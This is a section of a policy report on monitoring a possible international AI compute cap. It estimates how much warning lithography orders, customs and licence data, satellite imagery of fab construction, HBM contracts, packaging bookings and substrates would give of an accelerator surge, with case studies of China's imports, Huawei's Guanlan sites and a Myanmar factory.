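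### Phone chips, memory and accelerators

Even when an order is visible, it may not show which chips the machine will make. A fab can switch a scanner from phone chips to accelerators without telling ASML. An EUV order suggests advanced logic or advanced memory, but a DUV order reveals little about the type of chip, because DUV machines print most of the layers in nearly every kind.

Memory makers placed 59% of ASML's bookings in the first quarter of 2024, according to AllMind's *ASML Q1 2024 Earnings Call*. Only €656 million of that quarter's €3.6 billion in bookings was for EUV machines. Two years later, memory makers accounted for half of ASML's revenue, and South Korea, home of Samsung and SK hynix, accounted for 45%. Some of the machines they buy will make DRAM for HBM and others will make ordinary memory, and the buyer can change a machine's use after it arrives.

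A large order for advanced packaging machines would be better evidence of an accelerator surge than a large order for EUV scanners, because accelerators use most of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity. In 2025 ASML shipped its first scanner for advanced packaging, the XT:260, which it describes as up to four times as productive as existing equipment. Even a large order for the XT:260 would not prove a surge, since the machine can also help make image sensors, displays and photonic chips.

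### Customs records, licences and other suppliers

Most advanced scanners are shipped across a border, so customs offices record them. International tariff codes put chipmaking machines in their own category, and China publishes monthly imports by product and country of origin about three weeks after the month ends. Observers can compare these figures with the exporting country's records, so a government that altered its own data would risk exposure. However, the warning comes late, because customs offices record a machine when it arrives, after most of the lead time has passed. For an EUV machine with a total lead time of two years, perhaps eight to eleven months would remain when the figures came out.

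Export licences can give notice of a purchase before the machine ships. The Netherlands requires them for DUV immersion machines, which print through a thin layer of water to produce finer patterns, and for EUV machines. The European Union added DUV immersion machines to its common control list in November 2025. A licensing office usually learns the buyer's name, the destination and the declared use, which is more than customs statistics reveal. But the buyer supplies the declared use, and governments tend to keep individual licences confidential. General authorisations can also replace individual licences for exports to close partners such as the United States. Licensing is therefore likely to give more notice of a Chinese purchase than of an American one, and mainly to the Dutch government.

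A production line also needs machines that deposit films, etch patterns and inspect the results. The main suppliers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, all publish quarterly results with sales by region. A new fab needs their machines in rough proportion to its scanners, so an analyst can check one company's figures against another's. If sales of etching machines rise and scanner sales do not, chipmakers may be converting DRAM lines to HBM, which needs extra etching for its vertical connections. Alternatively, they may be getting finer patterns out of old DUV machines by printing and etching the same layer several times.

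SEMI, the industry's trade association, publishes quarterly equipment billings for the whole market, broken down by region, about two months after each quarter ends. These figures can show that a country is buying heavily, but they would rarely be the first sign of a surge because they come out late and the buyers aren't named.

Customs records would also miss part of an American surge, because etching and deposition machines that an American supplier makes in the United States and sells to a fab in Arizona don't cross a border. The scanners would still have to come from the Netherlands.

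### China's imports in 2023 and 2024

China's purchases before and after the Dutch export restrictions are the best real test of these traces. The Netherlands announced plans to license exports of the more advanced immersion machines early in 2023, and the rules took effect that September. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, and reached 49% in early 2024. Chinese customs recorded close to $40 billion in imports of chipmaking machines in 2023. In December alone, China imported about $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year before. SEMI put sales of all chipmaking machines in China at nearly $50 billion in 2024, about two-fifths of the world total.

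For the observation that China was importing far more machines, d was short, because newspapers reported the customs figures within days of publication. ASML told investors that Chinese customers had placed most of the orders in 2022 or before, and that it could finally fill them because other customers had postponed deliveries, so s was about a year or more. The bookings that ASML published in 2022 could have given earlier notice, but they were not broken down by country. The episode also shows that delivery slots can change hands quickly when demand elsewhere weakens.

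The purpose of the purchases was much harder to establish. Chinese customs data give the importer's province, which may suggest a company, but they do not show whether a scanner went to a fab for car chips, to one of SMIC's lines for Huawei's accelerators, or into a warehouse. ASML attributes its non-EUV sales in 2025 mainly to "mainstream" business in China, meaning older and simpler chips. Most of the machines probably are for such chips, but SMIC makes accelerator dies with DUV immersion machines, so even a small share of the imports could matter.

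In 2025, people still disagreed about what China's purchases of chipmaking machines meant. The Edge Singapore reported that China accounted for 42% of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter, up from 27% in the second. Analysts thought Chinese customers were buying ahead of tighter export rules, according to Particle's *ASML Signals 2026 Sales Holding Up as EUV Orders Surge*. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, dismissed concerns about stockpiling, according to Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge*. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected sales to China to fall significantly in 2026 after two very strong years, as quoted in TheFly's *ASML reports Q3 EPS EUR 5.49 vs EUR 5.28 last year*.

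By October 2026 ASML expected China to provide about 20% of the year's sales, or roughly €9 billion. The lower share does not show whether earlier purchases were a rush to beat export rules or a round of ordinary fab building, because purchases would fall after either one.

For a compute cap, China's possession of the machines may matter more than its reasons for buying them. About 95% of the systems ASML sold over the past 30 years are still in use, so scanners that arrived in 2023 could make chips into the 2050s. A party that had stockpiled these machines before a cap took effect could break out without ordering anything, and L could be as short as it is for idle lines.

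### If the machines are made at home

If a country bought scanners from its own industry, the purchases would not appear in ASML's accounts, Dutch export licences or customs records. Its imports would fall, and outsiders might take the fall as a sign of restraint. Second-hand sales within a country have much the same effect, because they involve no new order to a foreign supplier and cross no border.

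A country that built its own EUV machine would probably need years to make it productive. ASML began work on EUV in 1997 and shipped its first system in 2010, according to ASML's *Making EUV*. Customers took another nine years to release products made with it, because early machines were too slow to be affordable. China could move faster with its own EUV project, since it knows the approach works and can recruit people with EUV experience. Even so, a working prototype would probably give years of warning before large-scale production. This warning would come only once, because a country with a reliable machine could build more without foreign suppliers knowing.

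Orders for DUV lithography machines are a less reliable warning sign. Chinese toolmakers are already strong in etching and deposition but weaker in lithography. A domestic immersion scanner good enough for SMIC's accelerator lines would remove the biggest remaining reason to import chipmaking machines.

Orders for Chinese-made machines would still leave some commercial traces. Large Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC are listed companies, and their quarterly accounts include customers' advance payments, a rough substitute for bookings. The government could tell them to report less, but investors would notice the change. The machines may also contain imported lenses, lasers, valves and pumps, at least for some years. Customs offices would record those parts, although many have other uses.

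Foreign machines already in the country would still need spare parts too. ASML has had to redesign electronics for a model from the early 1990s to keep it running until at least 2035, because suppliers no longer support the original parts. A chipmaker cut off from ASML would have to do that work itself or take some of its scanners apart to repair the others. While ASML continues to service the machines, its engineers are likely to know which ones are running and how heavily they are used, which is better evidence than any published statistic. They could share this information only if their customers' contracts and the terms of the cap allowed it.

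## Factory construction visible by satellite

The lead times for lithography machines don't include the time needed to build a cleanroom. A party without a spare cleanroom needs about two years to build one, and anyone who buys satellite images can follow the work almost from the first day. Identifying the factory's purpose takes much longer. Work on three chip factories in the Chinese city of Shenzhen began in 2022. The press linked them to Huawei about three years later, and outsiders still disagree about who owns one of them and what it makes.

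### How a fab looks from above

According to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, a large new fab can have 40,000 square metres of cleanroom, the area of five or six football pitches. Building it takes about 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel, 600,000 cubic metres of concrete (around 75,000 mixer-truck loads) and 30–40 million hours of labour. Over a 20-month build, that is an average of 7,500 to 10,000 workers, who need car parks, canteens and often dormitories.

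| Stage | Months from ground-breaking | Signs in satellite images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site clearing | 0–3 | Bare, level ground, new access roads, drainage ponds |
| Foundations | 2–7 | Piling rigs, cranes, a concrete plant on site, a very thick slab |
| Cleanroom shell | 6–14 | A concrete floor with a grid of holes, then a wide roof on long steel trusses |
| Cooling plant and substation | 9–16 | Rows of cooling towers beside a utility building, transformers, new power lines |
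| Gas and chemical yards | 10–17 | Tall columns for separating nitrogen from air, storage tanks, pipe bridges to the main building |
| Water treatment | 10–17 | Open basins and round tanks |
| Machine installation | 14–20 | Lorries and crates at the loading bays, exhaust ducts on the roof |
| First production | 20–24 | Plumes from the cooling towers, full car parks |

The months are rough estimates for a two-year build. Vantor (2026), a satellite imagery company, lists some of the same signs, including new access roads and cooling systems, as ways to judge how fast construction is advancing.

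A floor with holes is one of the best clues that a building will be a chip factory. Air in a cleanroom flows down from the ceiling and out through the floor, carrying dust away from the wafers, so builders cast the floor as a concrete grid. They usually put the roof on within a few months, and after that an analyst can see the grid only in archived images taken while it was exposed.

Once the roof is on, the surroundings are more informative than the building. *Identification Features of Industries in General*, a US Army course on aerial photographs, teaches students to recognise factories by their fuel stores, substations and water sources. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) cites estimates that a modern fab uses about five million gallons (19 million litres) of water a day and that a leading-edge one uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Suppliers of gases and chemicals often build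 next door.

A warehouse has loading docks and a lorry yard but little power or cooling. A data centre, like a fab, has a large substation and rows of cooling units, and it usually has a long line of identical backup generators too. But it doesn't need bulk nitrogen, acids or a large wastewater plant. A site that has these as well as the substation and cooling units is probably a fab, or a factory for display panels or solar cells, which need similar supplies. These features don't show whether a fab makes car chips or accelerators. An unusually large substation hints at advanced chips, because EUV machines draw a lot of power, but a Chinese fab that makes accelerator dies with DUV machines would lack this sign.

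Optical images are enough for most of this monitoring. Commercial images can have pixels as small as 35 centimetres, as Lewis explains in *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, a chapter written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Radar images are harder to read, but radar works at night and through cloud, which often covers Taiwan and southern China. A series of radar images can show whether a steel frame is still rising.

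Thermal images help most after the building is finished, when they can show whether it is in use. SatVu notes in *Unlocking the operational reality of industrial assets* that sudden cooling at a normally active unit may mean a shutdown. Similarly, cold cooling towers beside a finished fab suggest that its cleanroom is empty or idle. Thermal images cannot show which chips a working cleanroom makes.

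Software can do some of the searching. In a test by Idaho National Laboratory, a recognition program's first guess was correct for 88% of substations, 68% of hospitals and 11% of drinking-water tanks. A similar program might find candidate sites by their substations, which people would then check. Semiconductor Digest reports that the industry expected to start only 18 new fabs worldwide in 2025, so a few analysts could look at every one each month.

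### How long construction takes

VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The data come from World Fab Forecast, an industry database. The average was 682 days, or just over 22 months.

| Place | Average, 1990–2020 | Average, 2010–2020 | New fabs, 2010–2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 642 days (21 months) | 27 |
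| China | 701 days | 675 days (22 months) | 95 |
| United States | 736 days (all the Americas) | 918 days (30 months) | 22 |

American fabs took 665 days to build in the 1990s, about the same as Asian ones, but a gap has opened since then. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, gave similar figures to an industry meeting, according to Semiconductor Digest. He said one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months, while American fabs take 38 months, counting permits and design as well as construction.

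VerWey's averages combine simple and advanced fabs and leave out extensions to existing fabs, although TSMC and Samsung often expand that way. Foreign companies also run most of the large advanced fabs in China, so a Chinese company working without foreign machines would probably build more slowly than the table suggests.

In this dataset, production begins with the first wafers. Finished accelerators take another six to eight months, so the total lead time from ground-breaking is roughly 27–29 months in Taiwan, 28–30 in China and 36–38 in the United States. An analyst who recognises a fab nine months after ground-breaking, when the grid floor is visible and the cooling plant is going up, would have about 19–21 months of warning in China and 27–29 in the United States. Large volumes would take longer.

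In the United States, permits and environmental reviews can reveal a planned factory before construction starts. VerWey cites a White House report which found that air-quality permits for some large projects took 12 to 18 months. Federal environmental reviews, where the law required them, averaged four and a half years. The government could waive both to speed up construction, but the waiver would probably be public.

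### Huawei's sites in Guanlan

In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei was the main force behind three chip factories in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, the city where Huawei has its headquarters. Satellite images from Planet Labs showed the complex in 2022 and again in April 2025, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. The newspaper linked the factories to Huawei mainly through people familiar with the matter and reporters' visits near the sites, according to its opening paragraphs, which are reproduced in OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*.

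Those insiders said Huawei itself ran one site, which would make 7-nanometre phone processors and Ascend accelerators. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) names the companies at the other two as SiCarrier, which grew out of a Huawei laboratory and makes chipmaking machines, and SwaySure, which makes memory.

The published accounts give only 2022 as the start of construction, so the public learned what the sites were 28 to 40 months after work began. Commercial satellites photographed the area throughout, so the wait for a first trace (s) was close to zero and nearly all of the delay was detection lag (d). An average Chinese fab starts production 22 months after construction begins. At that pace, production would have started six to 18 months before the sites were publicly identified, too late for the disclosure to serve as a warning.

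Huawei seems to have been slower than average. According to TrendForce's summary of the report, the plant was at least another year from full operation because Huawei planned to rely heavily on untested Chinese machines. If so, the public had a year or more of warning because of export controls on foreign machines rather than prompt detection. But heise online, summarising the same report, wrote that the plant was already in operation, which would leave little or no warning.

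Parts of the story came out before the Financial Times report. In 2022 Bloomberg used satellite images to show that PXW, a start-up run by a former Huawei executive, had nearly finished a separate fab near Huawei's headquarters. It covered more than 30 football pitches, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Seems to Use Chinese Semiconductor Startups to Evade US Sanctions*. Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned in August 2023 that Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building three more. If those three were the Guanlan sites, the lag falls to between eight and 20 months. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described a wider Huawei network that included SwaySure, about six months before the Financial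 Times report.

Governments may well have known sooner than the press. Lewis considers the best commercial images nearly as good as those from spy satellites, so any advantage governments had probably came from informants, intercepted messages and trade records. The United States had already put PXW on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, by the time Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2024. The public lag of 28 to 40 months is therefore best read as an upper limit for a state with good intelligence.

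### What the Guanlan images left open

The images could not establish who owned the factories. All three had the same distinctive style, which suggests but does not prove a common builder or client. Huawei told the Financial Times that it had no plans for plants of its own, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China aims to triple AI chip output, reducing Nvidia's dependency* (2025). Tsai and Li report in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, citing the South Korean outlet The Elec, that the supposed Huawei plant was probably SwaySure's. If so, the press had described a memory fab as an accelerator fab.

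The plants' process and output were just as uncertain. The 7-nanometre figure came from insiders, because satellite images cannot show transistor size. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year, and two more in 2026. Together the three might exceed the capacity of similar lines at SMIC. Free Malaysia Today's summary of the report leaves their ownership unclear and does not say whether they are the Guanlan plants. The Tom's Hardware article *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* expressed doubt that Huawei's own fab was good enough yet to make data-centre chips.

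As of July 2026, Huawei still relied on SMIC for its processors, according to TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 accelerators to depend heavily on SMIC for logic, and bases its estimate of their Chinese-made HBM on two memory makers outside Huawei's network, CXMT and XMC. The Guanlan sites have probably made few accelerators so far, but this is an inference from other companies' output.

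The newest reports concern memory. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, describes a state-backed plant that Huawei and SwaySure are reportedly building in Shenzhen. The details, including a capacity of around 140,000 wafers a month, come from a single account on X, according to tbreak, and Huawei denies the story. Satellite images should easily show whether a plant that large is being built, but finding out whether Huawei controls it would again require inside sources.

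### A suspect factory in Myanmar

Arms-control analysts faced the same limits in Myanmar. In January 2014 the weekly Unity Journal alleged that the government had been working on a secret chemical weapons factory since 2009. Officials said it was a standard munitions factory, detained reporters and tried to confiscate the issue.

Dill and Lewis (2014), in *Suspect Defense Facility in Myanmar*, found the site in commercial satellite images and matched it to the newspaper's photographs. An image from 2004 showed only farmland, one from 2009 showed the first foundations, and later ones showed five large buildings (about 200,000 square metres of floor space), a security fence, helicopter pads and a 630-metre tunnel. A nearby village had disappeared by 2014. The images confirmed what villagers had told the newspaper about the location, the dates and the loss of their homes.

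Dill and Lewis could not determine the factory's purpose from the images. Possible roof vents, exhaust stacks and a few tanks were consistent with a chemical plant. In the later account for NTI, Lewis wrote that the factory looked exactly like others built by Myanmar's Directorate of Defense Industries. The resemblance supports the idea that it made arms, but does not show whether they were chemical weapons.

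The public lag was about five years, and it ended because local people talked to a newspaper. In Guanlan, it ended because insiders talked. In both cases, images of the construction had been available for years, but few people had a reason to study those sites. A treaty inspectorate would always have a reason to look, so its lag could be much shorter.

Satellite monitoring would also have to avoid false alarms. Lewis recounts that in 2009 a former IAEA official told the Associated Press that Syria was building a uranium enrichment plant. Independent analysts matched the building to photographs of an East German-built textile factory, and a German reporter later found the engineer who had run the project. A fab is easier to identify than a textile or arms factory, because few other industries need the same gases, chemicals and water. But telling whether a known fab makes accelerators or phone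 chips is as hard as telling whether an arms factory makes shells or nerve gas.

### Existing shells and packaging plants

A party that already has a suitable building can skip every stage before machine installation. Some governments provide such buildings in advance. VerWey describes industrial estates in Singapore that offer ready-made factories with chilled water, bulk gas, high ceilings and vibration protection. A party could also build a spare shell before a cap took effect. Semiconductor Digest estimates that the building accounts for $4–6 billion of the more than $20 billion cost of a complete fab. Chipmakers often have an innocent reason to build ahead of demand.

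If such a party already had the machines, it would need nine to twelve months to install and qualify them and make the first finished chips, compared with more than two years if it started from bare ground. The remaining signs would be deliveries, extra cooling towers and new heat from the roof. Taking a monthly thermal image of every empty shell would be cheap and would probably give more than half a year of warning.

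The machines could also arrive unnoticed. Patel and colleagues point out that a company can have them delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. They also cite Pengjin, a start-up that was free to import most foreign machines and was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, which was not free to import them. A satellite image can show that the two are neighbours, but a machine delivered to Pengjin could quickly be moved to PXW, so its delivery address is weak evidence of which fab will use it.

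Packaging plants are harder to recognise than fabs. Their cleanrooms are less strict, they need no EUV machines, and they use less water, power and gas, so from above they can look like ordinary light industry with a large air-conditioning plant. They can also be set up in old buildings. In 2024 TSMC bought a display-panel factory in Tainan, Taiwan, from Innolux to convert it for packaging.

A new CoWoS plant is better evidence of an accelerator surge than a new fab, but it is much less likely to stand out to monitors in a satellite image.

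### Whether anyone could hide a fab

The Guanlan sites support Koopmanschap and Barten's view that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today. The buildings were in full view, although outsiders were slow to understand them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* similarly rates watching for new fabs as facing no technological hurdles, but says surveillance and inspection of working fabs would take significant effort.

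Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to hold for some years and then weaken as a violation comes to require less computing power, and therefore fewer chips and a smaller fab. They add that a hidden data centre of the same capacity would still be harder to find than the fab that supplied it.

Under a strict cap, visible factory construction may already be a weaker warning sign. The lowest training limit among current proposals corresponds to about 325 H100e. At ten accelerators per wafer, an experimental line processing only 100 wafers a month could print the logic for 325 accelerators in about ten days. If each chip were half as fast as an H100, as Huawei's best chip is, reaching the limit would take about three weeks. A line of that size could fit inside a research centre. Tsai and Li count ten Huawei research sites in three Chinese cities, some so large that many analysts suspect limited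 manufacturing there. The party would still need HBM and packaging, but for a few hundred accelerators it could use leftover stock.

Known fabs are the greater source of doubt. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, was preparing 7-nanometre production at an existing fab in Shanghai, according to Trivium China's *Hua Hong eyes 7nm chip production* (2026). It may be using older ASML machines, and the first volumes will probably be small, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The plant is thus gaining the ability to make competitive accelerator dies in a building that has stood for years.

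SMIC could triple its output of accelerator wafers without changing its process, by making fewer chips of other kinds. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and expected Ascend dies to need at most 20,000 of those in its baseline scenario. After the switch, the fab would receive the same deliveries and draw about the same power, so satellite images of it would show no difference. Shortages of HBM would still limit the number of finished accelerators.

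Even regulators with legal authority over a fab may not hear about changes inside it. VerWey describes an air-quality permit that let Intel make 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes at a fab in Oregon without notifying environmental regulators, as long as emissions stayed below an agreed limit. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would have to see the photomasks or count wafers by product, and chipmakers closely guard both their masks and their wafer counts.

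## Contracts for high-bandwidth memory, substrates and packaging

A fab that switches from phone chips to accelerators looks the same from above, but each extra accelerator also needs HBM, time on a packaging line and a substrate. Orders for HBM or packaging are much better evidence of an accelerator surge than orders for lithography machines, because few other products use HBM or the same kind of packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips took about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, and some of the rest went into Chinese accelerators. Substrate orders are weaker evidence because every large processor sits on a substrate.

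### From memory orders to accelerators

An analyst who knows the size of an HBM order can convert it into accelerators:

accelerators = (stacks ordered / stacks per accelerator) × packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after assembly. It matters here because the memory in a failed package is lost. Epoch AI puts the yield at 95–99% for the older version of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the version in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. Suppose a party orders three million stacks for the B300, a Blackwell accelerator that carries eight stacks of 36 gigabytes each. At a yield of 95% it gets

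3,000,000 / 8 × 0.95 ≈ 356,000 accelerators

The same formula gives the memory needed for a prohibited training run. A run at the loosest limit discussed earlier, 10^27 operations, takes about 325,000 H100e. A B300 does 16-bit arithmetic about 2.25 times as fast as an H100, so the run would need 144,000 B300s, with 1.2 million HBM stacks. At a rough price of $15 a gigabyte, those stacks would have cost about $660 million in 2025, or 2% of that year's $35 billion HBM market.

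The four American designers left about 10% of the market to everyone else, five times as much as this breakout would need, so even a good estimate of total HBM sales would not reveal the breakout. Inspectors would need to know who bought each batch.

Design changes can also alter how many accelerators a given amount of memory can supply. Many of the newest stacks have 12 layers of DRAM, but some customers are considering eight. SK hynix said in October 2026 that these customers want more stacks from the same amount of memory so that they can build more accelerators, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. The three million 12-layer stacks in the example contain 36 million DRAM chips. Stacked eight high, the same chips would make 4.5 million stacks, enough for about 534,000 accelerators, or 50% more. An analyst who tracked only gigabytes would miss this increase because the total memory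 would be the same. Each accelerator would have a third less memory, unless the maker switched to denser chips.

### How buyers contract for HBM

In 2026 a large buyer typically has two kinds of agreement with a memory maker. One reserves supply for about five years, and the other sets HBM volumes and prices each year.

Yearly talks on HBM supply end in autumn. On 29 October 2025 SK hynix (2025) announced that it had completed its talks for 2026. On 28 October 2026 it said that it had agreed 2027 volumes and prices with its main customers, according to 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*. The company published neither the volumes nor the prices.

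The long-term agreements are newer. 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, compares the terms offered by Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, and says that three years was the usual length only a year before. Customers commit to buying a certain quantity, but the two sides renegotiate prices every year or half-year, often within agreed limits. Samsung's agreements roll forward, so after a year a contract ending in 2030 becomes one ending in 2031. Micron's are the strictest, with a take-or-pay clause that makes customers pay even for memory they do not collect.

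| Maker | Long-term agreements | Share of output | Money paid or pledged in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | 5 signed, 5 in final talks (July 2026) | 60–70% of DRAM and flash memory capacity, as a plan | Prepayments, about a quarter of them received by August |
| SK hynix | 14 (October 2026) | More than half of 2027 and 2028 capacity | Deposits of undisclosed size |
| Micron | 26 (September 2026) | More than 75% of 2027 output | $32 billion, mostly cash deposits |

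The Samsung figures come from 박's comparison and Wang (2026), *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*. The SK hynix figures come from Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, and the Micron figures come from 鲍 (2026), *美光电话会*. Micron also reports about $150 billion of contracted sales not yet delivered, and says customers have already signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM.

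These numbers show that customers are committing far ahead, but they are a poor guide to accelerator production because most of them combine HBM with ordinary DRAM and flash memory. A cloud company could ask for more HBM and less ordinary DRAM at its next yearly talks without signing a new long-term agreement. *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom* (Shaik, 2026) gives separate figures, reporting that five-year contracts cover 70% of Samsung's general-purpose DRAM and all its HBM, but this is a press report and Samsung has not published such a split.

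A buyer might not need a long-term agreement. SK hynix intends to keep its capacity outside such agreements flexible and adjust it to the market (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*). In late 2026 this left little room for a newcomer, because customers were asking for more than twice what SK hynix could supply, but a cap could free up plenty of capacity.

Take-or-pay contracts could also leave customers with large stocks of HBM for an innocent reason. Some of Micron's agreements now run to 2031. If a compute cap took effect in 2028, customers would still owe money for memory they could no longer put into accelerators, and many would presumably take delivery. A cap agreement would need to cancel such contracts or specify who stores the memory.

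### Months from contract to accelerator

For a regular customer, the yearly deal comes four to 16 months before the finished accelerators. Memory delivered at the start of January can be in a finished accelerator by the end of February, four months after the October announcement, and memory delivered the following December can be in one a year later than that. The maker starts the wafers for the January stacks in the summer, before the two sides have agreed on volumes. For the earliest deliveries, the first trace is therefore the maker's own production plan, which outsiders do not see.

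An extra order outside the yearly round takes longer, because the maker has to start new wafers and may have to add machines.

| Source of the extra memory | Months to first extra accelerators | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stacks already in stock | 2 | Packaging and final test only |
| An existing HBM line with room for more wafers | About 8 | More than 6 months for the memory, 2 for packaging |
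| An ordinary DRAM line converted to HBM | 14–20 | Rough estimate, including new machines |
| A new memory fab | About 30 | SK hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju, South Korea |

SK hynix announced its M15X fab in April 2024 and opened the fab's first cleanroom 18 months later. It expects the fab to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, 32 months after the announcement. The 30 months in the table include time to install machines, make the first stacks and package them.

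Suppose a party places an extra order on an existing HBM line, the order appears in a quarterly report three months later, and an analyst takes two more months to understand it. The warning time is then 8 − 3 − 2 = 3 months. This estimate is optimistic, since none of the three makers publishes HBM orders by customer. The other routes give more warning only because they need machines or buildings that leave traces of their own.

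A new type of memory also has to pass qualification, in which the customer tests samples inside its accelerator before accepting large volumes. SK hynix finished supplying samples of its next-generation memory, HBM4E, in the second quarter of 2026 and was still going through qualification in October. Samsung needed about a year and a half to get its 12-layer HBM3E through Nvidia's tests, and the press reported on the delays throughout. A party in a hurry would order memory that had already passed, avoiding both the delay and the publicity.

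### Machines for bonding and testing

A memory maker converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM needs extra machines for the vertical copper connections, stacking and testing. The most specific to HBM is the thermocompression bonder, which joins a chip to the stack with heat and pressure, and ordinary DRAM does not need it. Etching machines and testers have many other uses.

Orders for bonders can become public unusually fast. Hanmi Semiconductor, a leading supplier, is a South Korean company, and the country's listing rules require companies to disclose any single supply contract that is large compared with their yearly sales. The filing appears within days, so s is close to zero, and it usually includes the customer, value and delivery date. In June 2024, Hanmi disclosed a 150 billion won (about $110 million) order from SK hynix for bonders to make HBM. Bonders take some months to deliver and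 install, and the first stacks and their packaging take another eight months, so an alert analyst might have close to a year of warning.

But the rule applies only to large contracts, so a buyer could avoid it by splitting an order. Companies can also ask to keep some details confidential. A buyer could also do without the newest bonders. Export controls keep Hanmi's bonders for newer HBM out of China, but SemiAnalysis argues that this matters little because older bonders can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. It considers the machines that make the vertical connections more important, and in September 2025 Chinese companies could still buy those from Japan. A lack of bonder orders is therefore weak evidence that nobody is expanding HBM production.

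For SK hynix, these machine orders are a more useful warning sign than satellite images of new buildings. The company will build the shells of its next fabs ahead of schedule, but open the cleanrooms in phases and install machines as demand requires, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). A finished shell might therefore stay empty for a year or more, and only the machines would show that production was about to rise.

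### Packaging capacity

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS packaging capacity or say who has booked it. Designers reserve capacity well ahead. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists packaging bookings among the long-lead commitments that will affect how quickly Nvidia can deliver H200 accelerators to China. In 2024 and 2025, TSMC's chief executive repeatedly said that CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 58.5% of CoWoS capacity in 2025.

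Bookings appear in the quarterly reports of American-listed chip designers as part of their purchase obligations, the total they have promised to pay suppliers. Nvidia's stood at about $50 billion in October 2025. That total combines wafers, memory, packaging and other parts, so an analyst can see that Nvidia expects to make more accelerators but not which input it has secured.

Analysts expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Adding a line to an existing cleanroom probably takes nine to 12 months, most of it spent waiting for machines. Converting an existing building takes somewhat longer. TSMC bought the Innolux display factory in August 2024, began moving in machines the following spring and aimed to start production in late 2025, about 15 months after the purchase. Building a packaging plant on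 bare ground takes about two years.

A party might also find enough packaging capacity without adding any. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity in the winter of 2024–25 but only 83–86% from the second quarter of 2025 on, because TSMC was expanding quickly. At the end of 2025, the remaining 16% was about 10,500 wafers a month. At roughly 15 Blackwell-sized packages per wafer, that could package about 150,000 accelerators a month, slightly more than the loosest training limit requires. Other customers were using some of this capacity, so less was actually available. It was still probably enough to package accelerators for a prohibited run within a few months, without new buildings or machines that could have revealed the effort.

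### Substrates, film and glass cloth

A substrate maker starts with a stiff core of glass cloth and resin, then adds layers of insulating film and copper on both sides and drills tiny holes between them with a laser. A PC processor may sit on a substrate of about 17 square centimetres. TSMC's larger CoWoS packages need 100 square centimetres or more, and more layers. Large substrates also warp more easily and fail more often, so accelerators take up a larger share of the industry's capacity than their share of the units it makes.

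The main makers of these boards are Ibiden and Shinko in Japan, Unimicron and Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea and AT&S in Austria. Ibiden has long been Nvidia's main supplier. The materials come from even fewer companies. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all of the insulating build-up film. Nittobo, also Japanese, makes most of the glass cloth that keeps large boards flat because it expands very little when heated.

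Substrates have been scarce twice in recent years. In 2021 and 2022, makers of PCs, servers and network equipment needed more substrates than suppliers could produce, and some buyers waited about a year. By 2023 PC sales had fallen and substrate makers had spare capacity. From 2025 the main shortage was in the glass cloth used in substrates, largely because of demand from AI. Lead times for some substrate materials lengthened to four or five months, and Nittobo, which makes glass cloth, did not expect major new capacity until 2027. A new substrate plant takes two to three years from decision to volume production.

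A shortage of boards is poor evidence of an accelerator surge, because AI had little to do with the earlier one. Film and glass cloth are even less specific to accelerators, since phone and server chips use them too. Epoch AI does not track substrates separately in its data on chip components, and includes them in auxiliary costs along with the board and final assembly.

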